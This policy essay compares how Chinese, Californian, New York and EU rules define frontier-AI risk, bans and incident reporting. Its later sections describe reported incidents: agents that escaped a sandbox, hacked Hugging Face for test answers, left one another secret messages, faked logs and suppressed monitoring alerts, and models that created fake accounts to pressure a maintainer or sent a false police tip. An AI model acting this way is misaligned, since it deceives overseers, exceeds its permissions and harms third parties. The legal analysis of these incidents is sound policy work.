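The draft guide's glossary comes closest to defining an advanced model numerically. It defines a "large model" as a deep-learning model that is trained on a large amount of data, can handle complex tasks and can generalise to some extent. A note adds that such models generally have at least 100 million parameters, depending on their tasks and the kinds of data they handle. The definition comes from a national standard published in 2025.

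A hundred million parameters is very small. Llama 3.1 405B has about 4,000 times as many. If a developer trained a 100-million-parameter model on the same 15.6 trillion tokens, the calculation would be:

6 × 10^8 × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 9.4 × 10^21 FLOP

The Chinese figure is less than a tenth of the compute above which the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose, and roughly a ten-thousandth of California's threshold. It separates large models from small ones and was not meant to identify frontier models.

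TC260 took its definition of "foundation model" from a draft amendment to an international standard. The definition covers any AI model that people can use for, or adapt to, a wide range of tasks in one or more fields, which is close to the idea behind the American laws. This is only a modest example of Chinese drafters adopting an international definition, because no government has much reason to dispute the term.

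Chinese researchers have written thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but these are not law. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework for developers with two kinds of threshold. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on further development or release. Zhang and colleagues quote one biological red line, "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Because a good textbook could also lower those barriers, the phrase depends heavily on the tests that go with it, which include WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two existing sets of biology questions. The American companies' policies have the same gap between wording and measurement.

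### Numbers for harm

Chinese regulators do measure harm in numbers when they grade ordinary cybersecurity incidents. The CAC's measures on reporting national cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025 and apply to companies that run networks or provide services over them. An appendix sorts incidents into four levels and gives figures for the top three. These are two of the criteria, and meeting either one is normally enough:

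| Level | People whose personal information leaks | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Especially major | More than 100 million | More than 100 million yuan |
| Major | More than 10 million | More than 20 million yuan |
| Relatively major | More than 1 million | More than 5 million yuan |

A hundred million yuan is roughly $14 million, about a seventieth of the property damage that California requires for a catastrophic risk. The thresholds serve different purposes, since the Chinese ones determine how officials handle an incident that has already happened. But they show that Chinese rule-makers are willing to put a figure on serious harm, and that figures set independently by two governments can be very far apart.

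The rules for AI emergencies are vaguer. In September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines on how providers of generative AI should respond to security incidents, which also use four levels of severity. The level depends on how important the affected services or data are, how much business is lost and how much harm society suffers. The newsletter AI Safety in China gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the top level. That example has no numerical threshold, and people could disagree about when misinformation threatens national security. The newsletter also found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guidelines, and none to other dangerous misuse or to loss of control.

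China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as an event likely to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. They say this definition is consistent with the most severe tier of China's natural disaster relief plan and with California's law.

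China's tiers are for natural disasters, and the researchers, not Chinese officials, applied them to AI. If the researchers are right, Chinese and Californian officials have independently settled on similar magnitudes for the worst kind of event. That is more encouraging than the spread of California's wording to New York and Illinois, because neither group of officials copied the other.

### No general AI law yet

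As of December 2026, China does not appear to have passed a general AI law or a binding rule with a threshold for frontier models. AI Safety in China described the legislature's revision of the Cybersecurity Law as part of a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of writing a new one.

That strategy may be changing. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. In October Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered new draft AI laws, but these were written by experts, not the government. Scholars have produced model laws before, and the lead drafters of two of them co-wrote the *Science* article, which favoured "a more cautious approach" to frontier models.

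Later that month Concordia AI also covered new Chinese export controls on AI, which regulate what may leave the country rather than what developers may build there.

### Shared concern or a different way of defining things?

These texts can be read as showing that China shares the West's concerns but has not defined them. Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the passages on weapons and loss of control among the most important additions in version 2.0. He says they brought existential risks "into policy considerations", in Sheehan and Singer's translation, but that is well short of defining those risks. Sheehan and Singer also conclude that TC260 wrote the framework mainly for a domestic audience and not to prepare for any particular international agreement.

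A list of thirty risks does not show how much a government would give up to prevent any one of them, and not all official or semi-official bodies treat the extreme risks as urgent. A later issue of AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority for governance, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

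The other reading is that the place to look for a Chinese definition is in administrative rules and technical standards, not statutes. Chinese law often states a broad duty and leaves these to supply the content. The generative AI measures are the best example. Article 4 refers to "core socialist values", a term at least as vague as "catastrophic risk". Less than two years later, Chinese officials had turned the article into a national standard, translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). It covers 31 categories of risk and, according to Zhang and colleagues, includes quantitative thresholds for evaluating models. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it spells out how to meet a binding rule.

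Standards have started to draw on the framework in the same way. TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement version 1.0 about four months after releasing it, and the labelling standards were in force within a year. The definition of "agent" in the draft guide comes directly from the glossary of version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States would. A single standard would also avoid the inconsistencies in California, where developers set their own thresholds.

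The second reading is right about the method. As in California, the lack of a statutory definition proves little about whether officials could write one. But by the same reasoning, some standard should specify how much help with a weapon is too much, or which acts count as escaping control, and none appears to do so. Zhang and colleagues, who are optimistic about China's system, acknowledge that its current measures mainly target content and security harms rather than catastrophes.

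They take the numerical thresholds in the national standard as a sign that regulators are willing to set standards based on capability. This slightly overstates what the thresholds show. They apply to tests of whether a chatbot will produce banned text, and a company can fix a bad result by training the model to refuse. A capability standard would require testing what a model is able to do, such as help someone make a nerve agent. Those tests are harder and more dangerous to run, and Chinese regulators have had much less practice at them.

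## Definitions that trigger disclosure and definitions that trigger a ban

Chinese officials can use "loss of control" loosely in guidance because no company risks a fine by reading it differently. The American state laws do impose fines, but for bad paperwork rather than for a dangerous model. Suppose a large developer in California wrongly concludes that its new model poses no catastrophic risk, publishes a thinner assessment than it should have, and releases the model. If officials accuse it of making a false statement, it can reply that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law firm A&O Shearman's guide, *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, puts California's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

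Under a ban, the same misjudgement would determine whether the company could release the model. A developer whose experts disagree can satisfy a disclosure law by publishing both opinions, but under a ban someone would have to choose between them. Both sides would also have good reason to dispute the definition's wording, because a few months' delay could easily cost a leading developer more than $1 million.

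The state laws come closest to a ban where they require large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company promises in its framework not to release any model above a threshold it has set, and then releases one, New York's attorney general will be able to seek a penalty. The company can hardly argue that the wording is too vague, since it wrote the framework itself, but it can also change the wording.

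### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 did contain a ban on large developers deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". (California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar clause.) The act's definition of "deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and testing, so a developer could not have avoided the ban by using a dangerous model only in-house. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or asked a court to order the company to stop.

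Legislators put numbers on critical harm but did not define "unreasonable". American lawyers often explain the word with a formula that a federal judge, Learned Hand, set out in 1947. It is unreasonable not to take a precaution if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a developer could prevent a $1 billion loss by spending three months and $20 million on better safeguards. Releasing the model without them is unreasonable if the probability of harm is above 2%. An expert who estimates 5% would stop the release, because the expected loss is $50 million. One who estimates 0.1% would allow it, because the expected loss is $1 million. The billion-dollar figure in the act doesn't help determine which estimate is right.

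The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected early on in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. A&O Shearman expected that regulators or courts would have to work that out.

The ban may have been in force for about a week. By its own terms, the act took effect 90 days after it became law, on 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the replacement, which dropped the ban, on 27 March. Nobody seems to have tried to enforce it during that week, and legislators had already agreed to remove it.

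### Why New York dropped the ban

The official explanation is that the bill was too vague. In her approval memorandum (number 76, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk), Hochul wrote that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes the passage, in which she also promises "clarifications", including published frameworks with standardised criteria and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The passage does not mention the ban or the phrase "unreasonable risk".

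The changes that followed are better evidence than the memorandum, and many of them had nothing to do with clarity. For example, legislators cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and removed the clause on when a developer is responsible for harm that someone else inflicts, which was one of the act's more precise parts. If the word "unreasonable" had been the only problem with the ban, they could have defined it or told the new office in the Department of Financial Services to do so. Instead, they dropped the ban, even though they gave that office the power to write rules.

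Industry pressure is a more plausible explanation. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies and start-ups wanted major changes and had suggested making the bill more like SB 53. Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, describes an attack ad against Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress. The ad came from Leading the Future, a political group funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The "gut reaction" of an anonymous source who had read the governor's draft was that the group had scared Hochul.

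Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions, and Bores had himself raised $250,000 for her campaign at a fundraiser. Lapowsky's sources also said that the governor's draft went further than Tech:NYC, the state's technology lobby, had wanted, which makes it less likely that she simply did what local companies asked.

The desire to match California's law best explains why the ban disappeared. Hochul first proposed replacing the whole act with an almost word-for-word copy of SB 53, which contains no such ban. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), legislators then negotiated some stricter terms back in, including the 72-hour deadline, but not the ban. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

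Lobbying probably helped persuade Hochul to adopt California's text, which removed the ban. The ban's vagueness may have played a part, but there is little sign that it was decisive. New York is therefore poor evidence that a ban on catastrophic risk is impossible to draft. The state senate passed one by 58 votes to 1, and no court had to interpret it.

The replacement still contains a prohibition, but a very different one. The New York State Senate's text bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The rule is precise because it doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is, and an official can apply most of it by checking whether the form is on file.

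### Two European bans and their guidelines

The EU has banned certain AI practices since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025. Article 5 of the AI Act originally listed eight banned practices. The Future of Privacy Forum's series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the Act the first law to draw red lines for AI. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €3.5 billion, roughly a thousand times New York's highest fine.

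The European Commission published its draft *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days after the bans began to apply. In a cover note, officials called legal clarity "essential" because the bans bound companies directly. The guidelines are "well over 100 pages long", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Like the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, they are not binding.

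Two of the bans show how much the guidelines had to add:

| Ban | What the Act requires | What the guidelines add |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques | No human has to have intended to deceive |
| | The aim or effect of "materially distorting" behaviour, so that people make a decision they would not otherwise have made | Lawful persuasion does not count |
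| | Significant harm, either actual or reasonably likely | The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic |
| Social scoring | Evaluating or classifying people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics | Profiling can count as evaluation |
| | Bad treatment in an unrelated context, or treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate | Examples of banned and permitted scoring |

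Each ban applies only if all of its conditions hold and someone has put the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.

**Harmful manipulation.** Suppose a companion chatbot pretends to be in distress whenever a user tries to cancel a €10 subscription, and many users stay. This is manipulative and changes people's decisions, so the remaining question is whether the harm is significant. Losing €10 is not significant harm for most people, but a user who spends €15,000 of savings on upgrades has clearly suffered it. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* explains that officials can consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether it is lasting and irreversible. Without a threshold figure or any weighting of these factors, officials could still disagree about a user who loses €600, or about a million users who lose €10 each.

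The guidelines did settle the larger question of whether the ban requires intent. A company that read only the phrase "purposefully manipulative" could have concluded that accidental manipulation was legal. DLA Piper (2025) reports that the Commission does not require human intent, as long as the system uses the technique. The Act's drafting history supports this. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the Future of Privacy Forum recounts that later changes added manipulation and deception, and extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it. This matters for AI because a model can learn in training to keep users talking through emotional pressure, even if no engineer wanted it to.

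EU lawmakers used the word "materially" even though it is hard to define, a problem The Future Society's experts also raised. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission describes lawful persuasion as transparent and respectful of individual autonomy. That description rules out the chatbot's fake distress, but it is less clear whether it rules out an honest sales pitch that a model has tailored to each customer's anxieties.

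A bank can normally refuse a loan because the applicant has missed earlier repayments, since it is using financial behaviour to make a financial decision. A city that denied someone a nursery place because of unpaid parking fines would probably breach the ban on social scoring, because it would be penalising them for behaviour in an unrelated part of life. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) cites a harder case from the Commission, in which an insurer uses people's spending and other financial information to decide who can have life insurance. The Commission considers this unacceptable, although an insurer might argue that spending on cigarettes is relevant to life expectancy.

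The Commission's example is a clear warning to insurers, but it provides no general way to measure how closely two contexts are related. A letting agency that scores tenants by their spending would have to argue by analogy.

By early 2026, no authority had announced any enforcement of the social scoring ban, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Companies may have been obeying it, or few may have wanted to do this kind of scoring. Regulators had also had their powers for only months. The EU had put the ban into law but had not yet shown that different authorities would apply it in the same way.

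### The ban on nudification

The 2026 amendments added two more bans, on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. The first covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, unless that person has provided "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Jarovsky (2026) sets out the wording in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* and notes that the maximum fines are the same as for the older bans.

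Lawmakers wrote these bans with more care than the 2024 ones. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they named the body parts that count as intimate and excluded cartoons, try-on apps that expose nothing intimate, and edits that only change a picture's background. They also treated providers and users separately. A user breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the banned material. A provider breaks it in either of two situations:

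1. The provider intends the system to make such material.
2. The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

The second situation could cover a general image generator that nobody designed for this purpose. It is the closest the EU has come to banning a model's release because of what other people might do with it, as New York's ban would have done. Investigators can test for "reasonable and adequate" safeguards much more easily than for "unreasonable risk", though the two phrases look about equally vague. They can enter requests, look at the pictures and count how often the safeguards fail.

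They would still need to decide how many failures are too many. If a service handles 10 million requests a day and one in 100,000 produces a banned image, it produces 100 banned images a day. The regulation's explanatory text accepts safeguards that follow the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, but it doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. A company and the people pictured could reasonably disagree about whether 0.001% is low enough.

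### What courts require

American courts can strike down a law as void for vagueness under the constitutional right to due process. Judges consider whether an ordinary person could tell what the law forbids, and whether it gives officials so much discretion that they could enforce it arbitrarily. The Reason Foundation's objection to New York's ban was essentially about arbitrary enforcement. Courts are strictest with criminal laws and laws that restrict speech, and more tolerant of civil rules for businesses, which can hire lawyers. New York's ban carried civil penalties and applied to a few very rich companies, so courts would probably have judged it leniently, unless a developer persuaded a judge that releasing a model is a form of speech.

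In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for certain risky crimes. To apply it, judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate how likely it was to injure someone. The Court said it did not generally doubt laws that apply a standard of risk to what a person actually did. New York's ban falls between these two kinds of law, because a judge would have examined a real model but would have had to imagine what other people might do with it.

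In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency relied on the phrase "unreasonable risk" to ban most products containing asbestos. A federal appeals court overturned most of that ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate, not because the phrase was too vague. In 2016 Congress kept the phrase but told the agency to ignore costs when deciding whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. If officials applied that approach to AI, the $20 million in the earlier example would no longer matter.

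Under the principle of legal certainty, European courts require rules to be clear and precise enough for people to foresee how they will be affected. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires the law to define any criminal offence in advance. The Court of Justice leaves some room for general terms. In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations challenged a pollution directive that punished "serious negligence" without defining it. The court upheld the directive because every member state's law already had a concept of negligence. Judges have no comparable body of law on subliminal AI techniques. The 2026 amendments describe the new bans as "closely tailored" and "prescribed by law", which suggests that the drafters expected a challenge.

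It is unclear whether any court has applied either doctrine to these AI laws, and few have had the chance. New York's ban lasted about a week at most, and the current New York and Illinois acts have not yet taken effect. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a guide from Davis Wright Tremaine, says the federal government may challenge California's and New York's laws, but for obstructing national AI policy rather than for vagueness.

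A law could pass both tests and still be too loose for a treaty. Courts use the tests to protect companies from unfair punishment, and judges can settle the meaning of a loose word over many cases. Britain's ban on "dangerous" driving is workable partly because judges have decided thousands of cases about it. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a court might see very few cases, and the first could arise from a disaster.

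### Banning a use and banning a capability

Article 5 of the EU AI Act shows that AI red lines can be written into law. The EU has banned some AI practices, using words such as "significant" and "disproportionate" to define them, and set very large fines for violations. The organisers of the Global Call are right to cite it as a precedent.

However, Article 5 is a precedent for a particular kind of red line, one that applies only when an identifiable company, public body or person sells or uses a system in a specified way. The ban on nudification stretches this condition furthest, but its drafters wrote that it should not stop providers from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. Article 5 does not apply to a dangerous model that a company has trained but not yet released or used.

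Some proposed red lines closely resemble Article 5. A ban on giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons would name the actor (a government) and the act (handing over that authority), so drafters could borrow the EU's method even though the subject is far more serious. A ban on models that can give expert help with a nerve agent would be much harder to write this way, because the danger exists before anyone has misused the model. Regulators would have to act on a forecast, as they would have under New York's ban.

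## What happened when the definitions were applied

The record is short and comes mostly from California, where SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. The record is still a first test of whether different readers of the definitions reach the same result. People have argued about whether a developer broke its own framework, and whether a cyberattack by AI agents was an incident that the law required the developer to report. Hardly anyone has publicly disputed which models the laws cover.

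### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much compute developers use, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Its paper *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026. These compute estimates don't establish which models meet the legal definitions, because some of the 30 may never have been on the EU market and outsiders rarely know how much synthetic data a developer generated. The revenue test has probably made little difference so far, because most companies known to train models at this scale earn far more than $500 million a year.

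No developer appears to have publicly disputed its status under any of the laws. When a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, the company said it was "confident in our compliance", which implies that the law applies to it. The Commission does not appear to have announced that it has designated a model below the EU threshold or exempted one above it. The lack of public disputes and exceptions is mildly encouraging for compute thresholds, though providers may have argued their cases in private.

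Outsiders can rarely check how much compute was used to train a model. Meta published the number of parameters and training tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, so anyone can estimate its training compute, but most leading developers now publish neither figure. The report that SB 53 requires with each new model must include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but need not include its training compute. The EU requires providers to document their compute for regulators, but not to publish it.

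Researchers therefore estimate training compute from evidence such as how many chips a company has, how long it trained the model and how well the model performs. Suppose they estimate that a model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The true figure is then between 1.7 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26. They can be confident that the EU's presumption applies, but they cannot tell whether the model counts as a frontier model under California law.

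In practice, outsiders find out that a model is covered when its developer publishes the documents the law requires. A company that wrongly decided its model was below the threshold would publish nothing, just like a company whose model really was below it. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

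### The complaint about OpenAI's framework

OpenAI has complained about the wording of a safety framework that it wrote itself. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level, and had therefore violated SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes these as safeguards against the model misbehaving, for example by sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities.

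OpenAI replied that the framework requires these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, who had also read the documents, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

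A court that accepted OpenAI's reading would still have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI has no definitive test for this, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

SB 53's good-faith defence covers false statements but not a developer's failure to follow its own framework. If the Midas Project is right about what OpenAI's framework required, OpenAI could not escape a penalty by showing that it had honestly misread the document. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no public action under SB 53 seems to have followed.

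The dispute gives reason to doubt that developers will supply the precision that legislators left out. Specialists wrote the framework for their own use, and informed people still disagreed about whether a safeguard had one condition or two. Nolan quotes Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, who called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

Developers sometimes apply their thresholds to their own disadvantage. In August, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that an upcoming model, Astra, reached the company's critical threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls.

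### What developers have to report

The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It is any one of the following:

1. **Tampering or theft.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
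2. **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. **Loss of control.** Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception.** A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

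In California, a developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report needs to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents, but officials don't have to review these reports.

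The EU's term is "serious incident". Article 3 of the AI Act defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

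Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for this, ranging from two to 15 days depending on the harm, with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights.

If a chatbot's advice led a user to kill himself, that could well be a serious incident in the EU. It would not be a critical safety incident in California, because the developer would not have lost control of the model and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. If spies copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was harmed, the developer would not have to report it in California, but the Code would require a report within five days. If an agent secretly switched off its developer's monitoring and did nothing else, California's law might apply, but the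 AI Act's definition would not, because no harm had followed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested these definitions. OpenAI was measuring how well agents built on two of its models could hack. It had put them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers.

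Nobody was injured, and the damage came nowhere near $1 billion. That rules out tampering, catastrophe and loss of control, and nobody seems to dispute it. Arnold and Llerena then worked through the requirements for deception and found all of them uncertain:

- **Did the agents deceive OpenAI?** They tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they may simply have used every means available, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide it.
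- **Was this outside a test designed to elicit it?** Arguably it was, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not a real attack on another company.
- **Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?** This is the hardest requirement to meet, because the financial harm was limited and most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential consequences of what it does.

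They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, was firmer, telling the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs is a very clear example of deceiving a developer's monitoring. The case for a duty to report was therefore stronger in September than when Snow spoke, but his office did not publicly change its position. It told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

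The remaining requirement is increased catastrophic risk. The act lists autonomous cyberattacks as one route to catastrophe, and hundreds of agents had just carried one out on a real company. But the attack did little damage, and it arguably revealed a risk that already existed. The legislature did not specify a baseline for measuring the increase, so neither reading is obviously wrong.

The deadline makes this worse, because a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but outside investigators took until late August to establish facts that help determine whether this was one. As Arnold and Llerena point out, incident reporting is supposed to produce that information, so the law should not require a developer to have it before reporting. The investigators also covered only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities in May. They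 agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

Most people who have applied the definition to this attack have concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it, and that agreement counts in the definition's favour. But they agree firmly only on death, injury and property damage, which are easy to establish but come too late to serve as a warning. The deception category could provide a warning, but it is the category that readers can't apply with confidence.

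Legislators had alternatives that did not require deception. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act both listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a possible safety incident. State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right that the bill covered this type of event, but it also required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so officials would have faced much the same argument about whether the attack met that requirement.

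OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but the company now wants a stricter law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that none of these triggered SB 53 either.

The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, would be easier to apply, because it lists a cyberattack as an example of a serious breach. But the EU's duties apply to models on its market, and at least one of the two models was unreleased, so the duties may not cover both.

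### Four other incidents

In another July test, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that ran the test, described this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and said that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", but the state definition covers only deception of the model's own developer, and this model was dishonest towards a stranger. The definition would also exclude a model that systematically deceived an outside evaluator, which is a strange gap when lawmakers want more outside evaluation.

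Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Working around a restriction subverts a control, but a model can do it openly, and Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

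In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku models are Anthropic's small models, and this one may have taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If so, SB 53 would not have required a report even if the tip had met every other part of the definition. The act encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

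OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. The incident was serious by any ordinary standard, since it stopped a leading company's most important work for eleven days. Whether it was a critical safety incident depends partly on how the model gained access, because a model can escape a control by finding and using an unblocked connection without deceiving anyone.

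The case that best fits the deception category has received much less attention. Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so in ordinary use, the exception for evaluations would not apply, and hiding an alert from the developer plainly deceives it.

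| Incident | Did the model deceive its own developer? | Was it outside a test designed to elicit this? | Critical safety incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Probably | Arguably | Depends on "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| Malicious code in the UK test | No, it deceived a stranger | Arguably | No |
| Claude's actions on real websites | Probably not in most cases | Yes, during internal use | Probably not |
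| OpenAI research model's internet access | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Agents that could suppress alerts | Probably, if they did it | Yes, if in ordinary use | Depends on "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

None of the five is known to have killed or injured anyone, so every one of them depends on the deception category.

The public cannot see how developers answered these questions. Developers can file incident reports confidentially, through a channel described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Large developers must also send Cal OES regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight, so officials may know more than they have said. From January 2027 Cal OES must publish an annual report on the incidents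 it has reviewed, but the information will be anonymised and combined. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, how to triage information about incidents.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The suit is the most important legal action so far against a frontier developer over model safety, but its main claims do not rest on the new definitions. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair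 Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53.

Both are general laws that long predate AI. A public nuisance is roughly a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public's rights, and courts have applied the idea to harms as different as polluted rivers and lead paint. Bonta argues that nothing more specific is needed. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes his summary of the law for cars and toys: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

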